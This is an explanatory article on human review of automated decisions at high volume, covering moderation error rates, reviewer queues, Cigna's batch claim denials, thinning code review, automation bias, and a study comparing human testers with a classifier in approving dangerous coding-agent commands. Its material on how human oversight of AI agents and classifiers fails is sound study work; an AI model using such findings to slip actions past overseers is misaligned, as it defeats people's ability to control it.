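# Human Review of Automated Decisions at High Volume

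## How automated decisions are made and where people review them

An automated decision is one that software makes about a particular case with little or no human involvement at the time. Banks use such software to block card payments, insurers to turn down claims, public agencies to decide who is eligible for a benefit, and social media companies to remove posts. Some companies now use it to approve or refuse the actions of software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which statistical models are fitted to past cases, while others follow fixed rules written by people. Human review means a person checks the decision at some point and can confirm, change or reverse it.

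Social media has the best public record of how many such decisions are made, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform to file a "statement of reasons" in a public database whenever it restricts a user's content or account. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected all 630.27 million statements that eight large platforms filed for the second half of 2025, about 3.4 million a day. Facebook filed 184 million, and TikTok and Pinterest filed 169 million each. X filed only 0.22 million, although it reported almost 21 million actions in its own transparency report.

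These are only the decisions to act, and only in the EU, so posts that the software scored and left alone do not appear. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, people post billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram every day, and most removals happen automatically. Meta's *Detecting violations* says the two services have just over 15,000 reviewers worldwide. Reviewers cannot read everything, so the practical questions are which decisions a person sees, when, and what that person can still change.

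### One post, from score to appeal

When a user writes a post containing a racial slur, three parts of the system may process it before any other user sees it. The detector is a model or rule that scores a case for one property, here hate speech, and takes no action itself. The policy layer is a separate, versioned set of written rules that set out what the platform may do given the score, the evidence and the context. The evaluator is a model or person, other than the detector, that assesses a flagged case against the policy before the platform acts.

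Not every platform has all three, but some do separate scoring from acting. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether content is hate speech and a separate system that determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a review team. The company can therefore change the rule for acting without retraining the model.

Suppose the detector gives the post 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold, the score at which the platform treats a case differently. In this invented example, the platform automatically removes posts above 0.95, sends those between 0.80 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and leaves the rest alone. It therefore removes this post without anyone looking at it. At 0.90, the post would have gone to a reviewer with time to ask who was speaking to whom. That context matters with slurs, since the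 same word can be hate speech in one post and not in another. Meta's *How review teams work* describes sending uncertain cases to staff with the right language and subject expertise.

Companies change these thresholds, sometimes for every user at once. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). A change like this leaves up many borderline posts that the filters would previously have removed.

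The woman whose post was removed had been quoting an insult that a stranger shouted at her, and she wants the post restored. Under the DSA, the platform must tell her that she can appeal to the platform itself, to an out-of-court dispute body or to a court. If she appeals to the platform and her complaint shows that the removal was unwarranted, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Whether or not it restores the post, it must give her a reasoned decision, made under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means" (Article 20, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). This may not entitle her to have a person read her complaint. An analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the text leaves room for staff to supervise only the overall process.

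If the platform turns her down, she can go to the out-of-court body free of charge. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* explains that the body's rulings do not bind the platform. The platform must still engage with them in good faith.

Many appeals against moderation decisions succeed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30 percent of them. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. Neither figure is the error rate of moderation as a whole, because people appeal when they think they have a case and most never appeal.

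### Counting the errors

Judging a detector requires several numbers that are easy to confuse. If a platform screens 1,000,000 cases a day and 5,000 are harmful, the base rate (the share of all cases that are harmful) is 0.5 percent.

The detector flags 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful cases, so its recall is 90 percent. Its miss rate, the share of harmful cases that it lets through, is 10 percent, or 500 cases. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, is 1.5 percent, or 14,925 of the 995,000 harmless cases.

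| Cases per day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 14,925 | 980,075 | 995,000 |
| Total | 19,425 | 980,575 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful, here 4,500 out of 19,425, or 23 percent. More than three in four flags are wrong, although the detector's false positive rate is only 1.5 percent, because that rate is a share of the harmless cases, and there are 199 of those for every harmful one. If the base rate were 5 percent instead, the same detector would flag 45,000 harmful cases and 14,250 harmless ones, and its precision would be 76 percent. A precision figure from one setting is therefore a poor guide to precision in another where harm is rarer.

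Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. The detector in the example gets 98.5 percent of cases right, but one that never flagged anything would get 99.5 percent right. The same problem appears in the platforms' self-reported figures for late 2025, which Trujillo and colleagues compiled. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation, and YouTube reported 0.99 and 0.0015 for user content. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Facebook's systems missed nearly half of what they should have caught and YouTube's missed almost all of it.

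Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the platform raises the score required for a flag, and recall falls to 70 percent while the false positive rate falls to 0.3 percent. The detector now flags 6,485 cases a day, 54 percent of them correctly, and misses 1,500 harmful cases, up from 500. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the same tradeoff in skin photographs, where a classifier set to catch more cancers will typically also flag more benign spots. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the detector's score does not measure.

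Misses are also much harder to count than false alarms, because nobody is looking at them. Meta reports the share of removed hate speech that its systems found before any user complained. That share rose from 23.6 percent when reporting began to over 97 percent by 2021, but it doesn't measure how much the company missed, as Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) acknowledges. In the running example, if users report 100 of the 500 missed cases and the platform removes those too, the software will have found 4,500 of 4,600 removals, almost 98 percent, while 400 harmful cases stay up. Meta therefore prefers prevalence, which measures how much violating content people see. Unlike the base rate, prevalence describes what remains after screening.

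### Where a person can stand

A reviewer's position largely settles which of these errors the reviewer can find.

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a decision takes effect only after a person approves it. If the platform sent every flagged post to a reviewer, the reviewer could clear the 14,925 harmless ones before their authors noticed anything, but would not see the 500 cases the system failed to flag.

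Or a person may watch while the system acts. The software removes posts on its own, and the operator monitors its output and can override a single decision or halt the whole process. The operator will rarely save an individual post but may notice that the system flagged 60,000 cases this morning when it usually flags 19,425 in a day. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has published guidance on both positions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight of a running system as the most consequential stage, since the operator can still intervene before the output takes effect. That holds only if the operator has the authority to intervene. *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for a formal mechanism that lets operators stop the system without fear of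 reprisal.

In an audit, a reviewer judges a sample of past decisions again to estimate how often the system errs and to correct its rules. The EDPS checklist gives 10 percent of the logs as an example of a sampling rate and calls for a sample that contains different kinds of outcome. The mix of outcomes matters for misses because an auditor who samples only removed posts can estimate precision but not recall. To find the 500 misses, somebody has to look among the 980,575 cases that the detector did not flag.

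On appeal, the affected person chooses the case, so the reviewer hears from people who noticed the decision, disagreed with it and complained. Someone whose hateful post stayed up will not appeal, but the post's target may, because out-of-court bodies in the EU also take complaints from users who reported a post that the platform left up. A user's report does not guarantee human review, though. Meta lets its technology decide automatically whether to act on reported content that it can analyse.

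Platforms combine these positions in very different proportions. TikTok reports to the EU database that it makes 91 percent of its decisions by fully automated means. X reports almost none, which is hard to believe because it makes nearly all its decisions on the day the content appears. Platforms are generally moving away from having people approve actions in advance. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, announces a phased move to "AI-first enforcement". Under the plan, people will still write the policies, test and monitor the models, and make the hardest decisions, including the final ruling when a user appeals the loss of an account.

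### What the reviewer is there to do

Lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what purpose the human should serve. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible purposes, some unrelated to accuracy, such as preserving jobs. Four expectations of human reviewers are common where decisions are numerous.

The most obvious reason to have people review automated decisions is that they catch errors. Crootof and colleagues describe the example of MIDAS, the fraud system used by Michigan's unemployment agency. Without any human involvement, it flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and began to seize wages and tax refunds when they did not answer. A later audit found that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer had been involved, 44 percent were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so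 the reviewers may not account for the whole gap. Still, they seem to have helped a good deal while letting through many false accusations.

People should also supply context that the software lacks. A program may estimate the risk of an operation on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them, and a doctor who knows the patient can correct it. The decision about the woman who quoted an insult needs the same kind of correction.

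Relins and Birks (2026), in their study of policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that someone still has to answer for the result when a model shapes a decision that an identifiable official used to make. The nearest person may be blamed for a design that somebody else chose. After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide. The ship's new steering system had allowed control to pass between stations without the helmsmen realising it, and according to Crootof and colleagues, nobody who developed or deployed that system faced any known consequences.

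A person affected by an automated decision expects to learn the reason for it, to give her side, and to have somebody consider what she says. A hearing like this has value even when the outcome stays the same, and a more accurate detector does not provide it.

All four take time, and some are meant to. Crootof and colleagues list "friction" among the nine purposes because a regulator may want a person in the process to slow it down. At high volume, the delay always falls on someone. If the platform in the example leaves flagged posts up until a reviewer approves their removal, 4,500 harmful posts a day stay visible while they wait in the queue. If it removes flagged posts immediately and reviews them only on appeal, 14,925 harmless posts a day disappear, and many of their authors will never appeal. Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait but does not make the detector more accurate. Under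 the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its operator has dealt with the risk. A system that automatically removed everything this detector flags would fail that test. The detector may still work well for selecting 19,425 posts a day for review, provided reviewers have time to check them.

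## Speed: how many decisions people can review

If a reviewer spends 3 minutes on each of the 19,425 posts that the detector flags in a day, the work takes about 971 hours. If breaks, training and meetings leave each reviewer 6 productive hours per shift, the platform needs 162 reviewers on duty each day. Posts arrive at weekends too, so if each reviewer works five days a week, the platform needs to employ 227, not counting cover for holidays.

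Reviewing all 1,000,000 posts would take 50,000 hours a day and about 8,300 reviewers. Nearly all of them would be reading the 980,575 posts that the detector did not flag, which include only 500 harmful ones, so they would spend about 98 hours finding each harmful post. Among the flagged posts, reviewers find a harmful one for every 13 minutes of work. The detector therefore saves a great deal of labour even though about three in four of its flags are wrong.

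These figures depend on the time per case. At 10 minutes, which is modest for a medical claim or a loan application, reviewing the flagged cases alone would take 540 people. Even at 3 minutes, and with all 15,000 of its reviewers on duty, Meta could review only about 1.8 million of the billions of items people post each day.

Software has no comparable limit. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) reports a test of a policy layer for software agents with 40,040 requests, many of them sent at the same time, and none failed. A person would need about 2,000 hours to judge that many at 3 minutes each. But the layer has three possible answers (allow, deny and review), and it sends any action that its rules do not cover to a person, whose queue can grow faster as the software works faster.

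### Why queues grow before reviewers are fully busy

The 162 reviewers supply 972 hours a day for about 971 hours of work, which leaves the whole staff a combined 45 minutes a day to recover from anything that goes wrong.

A reviewer who can judge 20 cases an hour averages 3 minutes per case, but cases arrive unevenly. Sometimes none arrives for 15 minutes and the reviewer sits idle, and then eight arrive together. The reviewer could not have used the idle time to judge cases that had not yet arrived, so a queue forms, and only spare capacity can clear it.

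Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for this situation:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here λ is the number of cases that arrive per hour, μ is the number the reviewer can judge per hour, and W is the average time in hours from a case's arrival to the end of its review. The formula assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently, that review times follow an exponential distribution, and that, on average, the reviewer can judge cases faster than they arrive.

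A second formula, Little's law, gives the average number of cases in the system, L, as the arrival rate multiplied by the average time in the system: L = λW. It needs far weaker assumptions and holds for almost any queue that is not growing without limit. For a reviewer who can judge 20 cases an hour, the two formulas give these results:

| Arrivals per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time in system | Average cases in system | Cases that take over an hour |
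|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 4 | 2% |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour | 19 | 37% |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 hours | 99 | 82% |

The last column assumes that the reviewer takes cases in the order they arrive. Between the first row and the last, the reviewer does about a quarter more work, but the average case takes twenty times as long from arrival to decision. This is because the delay depends on the gap between μ and λ. If 16 cases arrive per hour, the reviewer can handle four extra cases an hour, so a backlog of ten takes two and a half hours to clear. At 19.8 arrivals per hour, the reviewer can handle only one extra case every five hours, and the same backlog takes 50 hours. At 21 arrivals per hour, the reviewer never catches up, and the queue grows by one case an hour for as long as the overload lasts.

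Pooling reviewers' queues greatly reduces the time each case takes. If ten reviewers each have their own queue with 19 arrivals an hour, the average case takes an hour. If they share one queue with 190 arrivals an hour, the average falls to about 8 minutes, according to the equivalent formula for several servers. The reviewers are just as busy, but none sits idle while cases wait in a colleague's queue. When reviewers are busy 99 percent of the time, pooling cuts the average from 5 hours to about 32 minutes.

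Pooling only works if any reviewer can take any case. A platform with one reviewer for a rare language still has a single-server queue in that language, however many people it employs. Pooling also doesn't add capacity. Ten reviewers who share a queue can still judge at most 200 cases an hour.

Bursts are harder to handle because they break the assumption that cases arrive independently. A riot, a new kind of fraud or a faulty update to the detector can produce thousands of flags with the same cause, keeping every reviewer busy at once. Suppose the platform has 180 reviewers on duty, who can judge 21,600 cases a day and are busy 90 percent of the time. One bad day brings 60,000 flags. The reviewers end it 38,400 cases behind, and since they have room for only 2,175 extra cases a day, they need almost 18 days to catch up. With 162 reviewers, the backlog from the same bad day would take more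 than seven years to clear.

### What an overloaded operation does

Few operations would let a backlog run for seven years. Something else gives way first, and it's often something that nobody measures.

Suppose the platform can afford only 100 reviewers a day. They can judge 12,000 of the 19,425 posts flagged each day, which leaves 7,425. If the platform lets these pile up, 222,750 cases will be waiting after 30 days, and a new case at the back of the queue will wait almost 19 days. At a fixed review rate, the delay is proportional to the backlog, as Little's law implies.

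The platform could also leave the 7,425 cases unreviewed and treat them all the same way. If it chooses them at random, leaving the posts up would keep about 1,720 harmful ones online, while removing them would take down about 5,700 harmless ones.

Another option is to raise the threshold to the stricter setting from the previous section. With that setting, 54 reviewers can handle the flags and the queue disappears, but the detector misses three times as many harmful posts, and no reviewer sees the ones it misses. A manager who tracks only the queue would therefore think the change had worked.

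The remaining option is to spend less time on each case. If the 100 reviewers cut their time from 3 minutes to 1 minute 51 seconds, they can get through every flag. On paper, a person has still reviewed every flagged post, with no backlog or delay. Whether the reviewers still catch errors at that speed depends partly on their attention, which declines under load, and partly on whether they have time to open the evidence.

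### Seconds per case

The best-known example of very short reviews comes from American health insurance. In many states, a doctor working for the insurer must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours if each review had taken 3 minutes.

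Cigna's system, PXDX (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. According to former employees, it marks the claims that don't match, and a doctor signs the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took 10 seconds. Records show that a single medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. A reviewer who spent 3 minutes on each claim, six hours a day, would finish about 4,800 in forty working days.

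The reason seems to have been the cost of review. Ordinarily a nurse screens a claim and a medical director then reviews it, and former executives told ProPublica that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. For small claims, it was cheaper to pay the bill. With PXDX, denying them became cheaper than paying. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. If a full review cost even $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, so on these figures the denials made financial sense only if nobody read the files.

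Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was one of the patients. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PXDX denial.

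Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews take place after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from getting care. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PXDX approves, so the 1.2-second figure covers only denials.

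The report drew the attention of several state and federal regulators, and in May 2023 a US House committee asked Cigna for documents, ProPublica reported. Patients sued that July. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) repeats the 1.2-second figure only as an allegation, because at that stage a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. However, the judge looked at evidence on whether PXDX had handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, and found that it had not. Cigna had testified that every PXDX denial comes with a separate letter, and these three had received none.

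The judge also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to use of automated algorithm in benefit decisions allowed to proceed*. But he let the other plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes this decision to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs asked on October 30, 2026, to represent a class of 3 million people.

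### More changes than colleagues can read

Cigna's records are a snapshot of a system that had been running for years. Software development gives a better view of how review changes as the load rises, because programmers' tools record every step. A programmer proposes changes to the code by submitting a pull request, which a colleague normally reads and approves before anyone merges it into the main version.

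*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI coding tools to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

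The number of reviewers did not keep pace. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the pool of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The company adapted in several of the ways described above:

- The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent.
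- The share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 percent. Approvals without any comment stayed at about half.
- Delays grew and then shrank. In 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took up to 66 hours or more from first commit to merge, and the figure then came down as more of them bypassed human review. Among those that got a human review with comments, the slowest tenth still took 73 hours or more in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge.

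The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. So people apparently did about as much careful reviewing as before, and most of the added load was approved quickly or bypassed them. A reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say, so a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code. But it seems unlikely that the share of changes that deserve a comment halved, particularly as the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

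*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, similarly found that human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, whether or not AI had visibly helped to write it. People also reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it.

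Two common measures of harm barely changed at the company under the thinner review. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that the company accepts, fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share of reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, declined slightly.

The merge rate shows that the extra work did not get stuck. It is very weak evidence of whether reviewers still caught errors, because a reviewer who approves everything without looking produces a merge rate of 100 percent. The revert rate is better evidence, since it depends on what happens after the merge. If reviewers had begun to approve much more badly broken code, developers should have had to undo more of it. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes afterwards. Within a week of such a change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix, but also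 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so these developers seem to have been busier in general, not just with fixing mistakes.

This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault and chooses to undo the change rather than patch it. Revert rates therefore miss undiscovered security holes and code that works today but that no one at the company understands. The rates may also have stayed flat because the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, because much of the earlier human review caught little, or because the damage takes longer to appear than the study lasted. To tell these apart, the company would need to have people carefully read a sample of unreviewed changes.

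### What a review costs

Companies limit human review because people are usually the expensive part. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that for an AI agent doing customer service in a bank, human oversight accounts for 70 to 75 percent of the variable running costs, and the model itself for 20 to 25 percent. The firm expects experts to review 10 to 20 percent of an agent's runs when it brings new customers into a bank. These figures are rough, since McKinsey is a consultancy describing its own analysis and gives no method. They also apply to only one kind of work, and others, such as writing code, use far more computation.

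The running example gives a similar result, with human review of 2 percent of the posts costing several times as much as screening all of them with a leading model. Suppose a reviewer costs $40 an hour, including overheads, so that a 3-minute review costs $2. Reviewing the day's 19,425 flags then costs about $38,900, or $8.60 for each harmful post found. McKinsey puts the price of a leading model in July 2026 at about $5 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $30 per million of output. If the detector were such a model and used 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens per post, screening all 1,000,000 posts would cost about $8,000 a day. With McKinsey's lightweight comparison model, it would cost about $325.

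By McKinsey's breakdown of costs, halving the price of the model would cut the bank's variable costs by 10 to 12 percent, while halving the amount of human review would cut them by about 36 percent. McKinsey therefore advises companies to redesign their work so that fewer cases need human review and each review is simpler. This is sensible if the cases people no longer review did not need it. But the company saves just as much if they did, and the resulting errors usually harm somebody else, as happened to van Terheyden until he appealed.

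### Decisions that can wait and decisions that cannot

When a customer taps a card to pay, the bank has a few seconds to approve or refuse the payment. A 3-minute review takes too long, even if a reviewer is free, so software has to decide alone. People can only set the rules and thresholds beforehand and handle complaints about blocked cards afterward. A reviewer can unblock a card after a complaint, but by then the customer may already have missed the train she was trying to pay for.

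Insurance claims for past treatment are much less urgent. Cigna says its reviews take place after the care, so nobody needed an answer in 1.2 seconds. A patient who has already paid the bill wants her money back soon, but waiting a week for a doctor to read the file would not affect her treatment. The limit on Cigna's reviews was money for reviewers rather than time.

Many decisions fall somewhere between. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for an hour, and a software agent can pause before it deletes a database. In these cases the deadline matters more than the average wait. The reviewer in the table who is busy 95 percent of the time decides a case an hour after it arrives, on average, and would miss a one-hour deadline in 37 percent of cases. To meet that deadline 98 percent of the time, the bank can send her at most 16 cases an hour, which leaves her idle for a fifth of her shift.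 A manager cutting costs will remove that idle time first, because it looks like waste in a staffing report.

The bank also needs a rule for transfers that no one has reviewed when the hour runs out. If it approves them, an overload lets fraud through, and a fraudster can cause an overload on purpose by sending a flood of suspicious transfers. If it refuses them, an overload blocks honest customers. The platform faces the same choice if it holds flagged posts for no more than a day. On the day with 60,000 flags, its 180 reviewers would judge 21,600 posts, and the platform would apply its default rule to the other 38,400.

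## Attention: why reviewers miss errors

Even with enough reviewers to clear the queue at 3 minutes per case, a reviewer can still look straight at a mistake and approve it. Psychologists have studied three causes closely: attention falls during long periods of monitoring, people overlook things they rarely see, and people tend to accept a machine's answer. All three can affect a reviewer at once, but they call for different remedies and lead to different predictions about what happens when the detector improves.

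### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, operators of British airborne radar kept missing German submarines. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. His best-known test asked people to watch the pointer of a clocklike device for an occasional double step. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that detection declined after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the task, or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

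Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory distinguishes a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell signals from noise) from their criterion (how much evidence they need before reporting a signal). In 1963 one pair of researchers found that people on watch became more cautious about reporting, while another pair found that their sensitivity fell. A third possibility is that people stop looking for a while because they are daydreaming or half asleep. Telling reviewers to report doubtful cases might recover some misses if they have become too cautious, but it would not help if they have stopped looking.

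Many of these experiments used signals that appeared only briefly. A flagged post stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, so the findings apply more directly to an operator watching a running system than to a reviewer working through a queue.

If reviewers missed errors only because of how long they had been watching, a better detector would not help a reviewer who kept the same hours. It would help if it produced fewer flags and the platform shortened shifts as a result. If the platform cut staff instead, each remaining reviewer would watch for as long as before.

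### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. People missed about 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30 percent when only 1 percent of the pictures did.

They also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, attributes much of the effect to a shift in criterion, meaning that people who rarely find anything become more willing to decide that nothing is there. When targets are very common, the criterion shifts the other way, and people miss fewer targets but raise more false alarms.

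Experts are subject to the effect too. Wolfe and two colleagues collected 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, and had radiologists read them as a single set. They also slipped the same images into a hospital's normal work over many months, where only three or four patients in a thousand have cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the radiologists missed 12 percent of the cancers when they read the images as a set and 30 percent of the same cancers during normal work. Wolfe describes similar results for people who read cervical cancer tests and for newly trained airport screeners.

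Even rarer targets can be harder to spot. Players who screened luggage for 78 forbidden items in a game spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the running example, about 0.05 percent of the posts that the detector didn't flag are harmful, so an auditor who reads those posts to estimate the miss rate is looking for something rarer than the rarest items in the game.

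Some of these misses may be mistaken keypresses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people respond too hastily when targets are rare, and that they avoid many of the misses if they can correct their last answer. That is a good reason to give reviewers an undo button. Mistaken keypresses are a less likely explanation for the radiologists' misses, because the radiologists were doing their ordinary clinical work rather than pressing keys in a laboratory.

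People also miss what they are not looking for. In another experiment that Wolfe describes, researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a chest scan and asked 24 radiologists to search the scan for lung nodules. Only four reported the gorilla. A reviewer who has to confirm that a post is hate speech may likewise overlook somebody's home address in it.

As a detector improves and errors become rarer, a reviewer has to work longer to catch each one. Suppose she checks 10,000 automated decisions at 3 minutes each, which takes 500 hours. If half of the decisions are wrong and she misses 7 percent of the errors, she catches 4,650 and lets 350 through. If a better detector gets only 1 percent wrong and her miss rate rises to 30 percent, she catches 70 and lets 30 through. Far fewer errors get through, but each one she catches now takes about seven hours of work instead of six and a half minutes.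 Her employer will probably question whether her work is worthwhile, although it still matters to the 70 people whose cases she corrected.

These miss rates come from a picture search, so the numbers for text or insurance claims will differ. In the running example, 77 percent of the flags are wrong, so the rarity of errors is not yet a problem for reviewers of flagged posts. It would become one if the detector's precision approached 100 percent.

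### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the case deserves. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two kinds of error that this bias produces. In an error of commission, a reviewer follows wrong advice, for example by removing a harmless post because the detector flagged it. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a harmful post because the detector did not flag it.

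A reviewer who agrees with a wrong machine might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement doesn't prove bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a stricter measure. Researchers record people's own judgements, then show them wrong advice and count how often they give up a correct answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. An interface that lets reviewers approve with one click but requires them to fill in a form to reject therefore makes approval more likely.

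Reliance can also grow with use. Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Over time, people relied more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think the problem through. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

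However, people do not always defer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. A judge who does this will ignore some good advice as well as some wrong advice.

Over months or years, reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that operators of automated systems get less practice as the automation improves, and so are least prepared when they have to step in. They reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they argue, returns results for a person to assess, whereas an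 agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan that the person has to keep track of. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and much of its evidence about AI comes from self-reports and from other tasks, such as essay writing.

Automation bias should make reviewers trust a detector more as it improves, and so correct a smaller share of its remaining errors. If they accept everything, the final error rate is the detector's. Reviewers may also correct a smaller share because errors have become rarer. Hiding the detector's answer can separate the two explanations, since it should help reviewers who miss errors out of deference but make little difference if the cause is rarity.

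### One dangerous command in a long session

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a large test of human approval, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. It compares two modes of Claude Code, a coding agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the agent asks the user for permission before it runs a command. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead.

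Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier.

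The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
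| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. Adding a person to the classifier therefore raises the share of commands blocked by about half a percentage point. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that it allowed, rather than 6. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, which weakens the case for relying on a reviewer to catch the software's mistakes.

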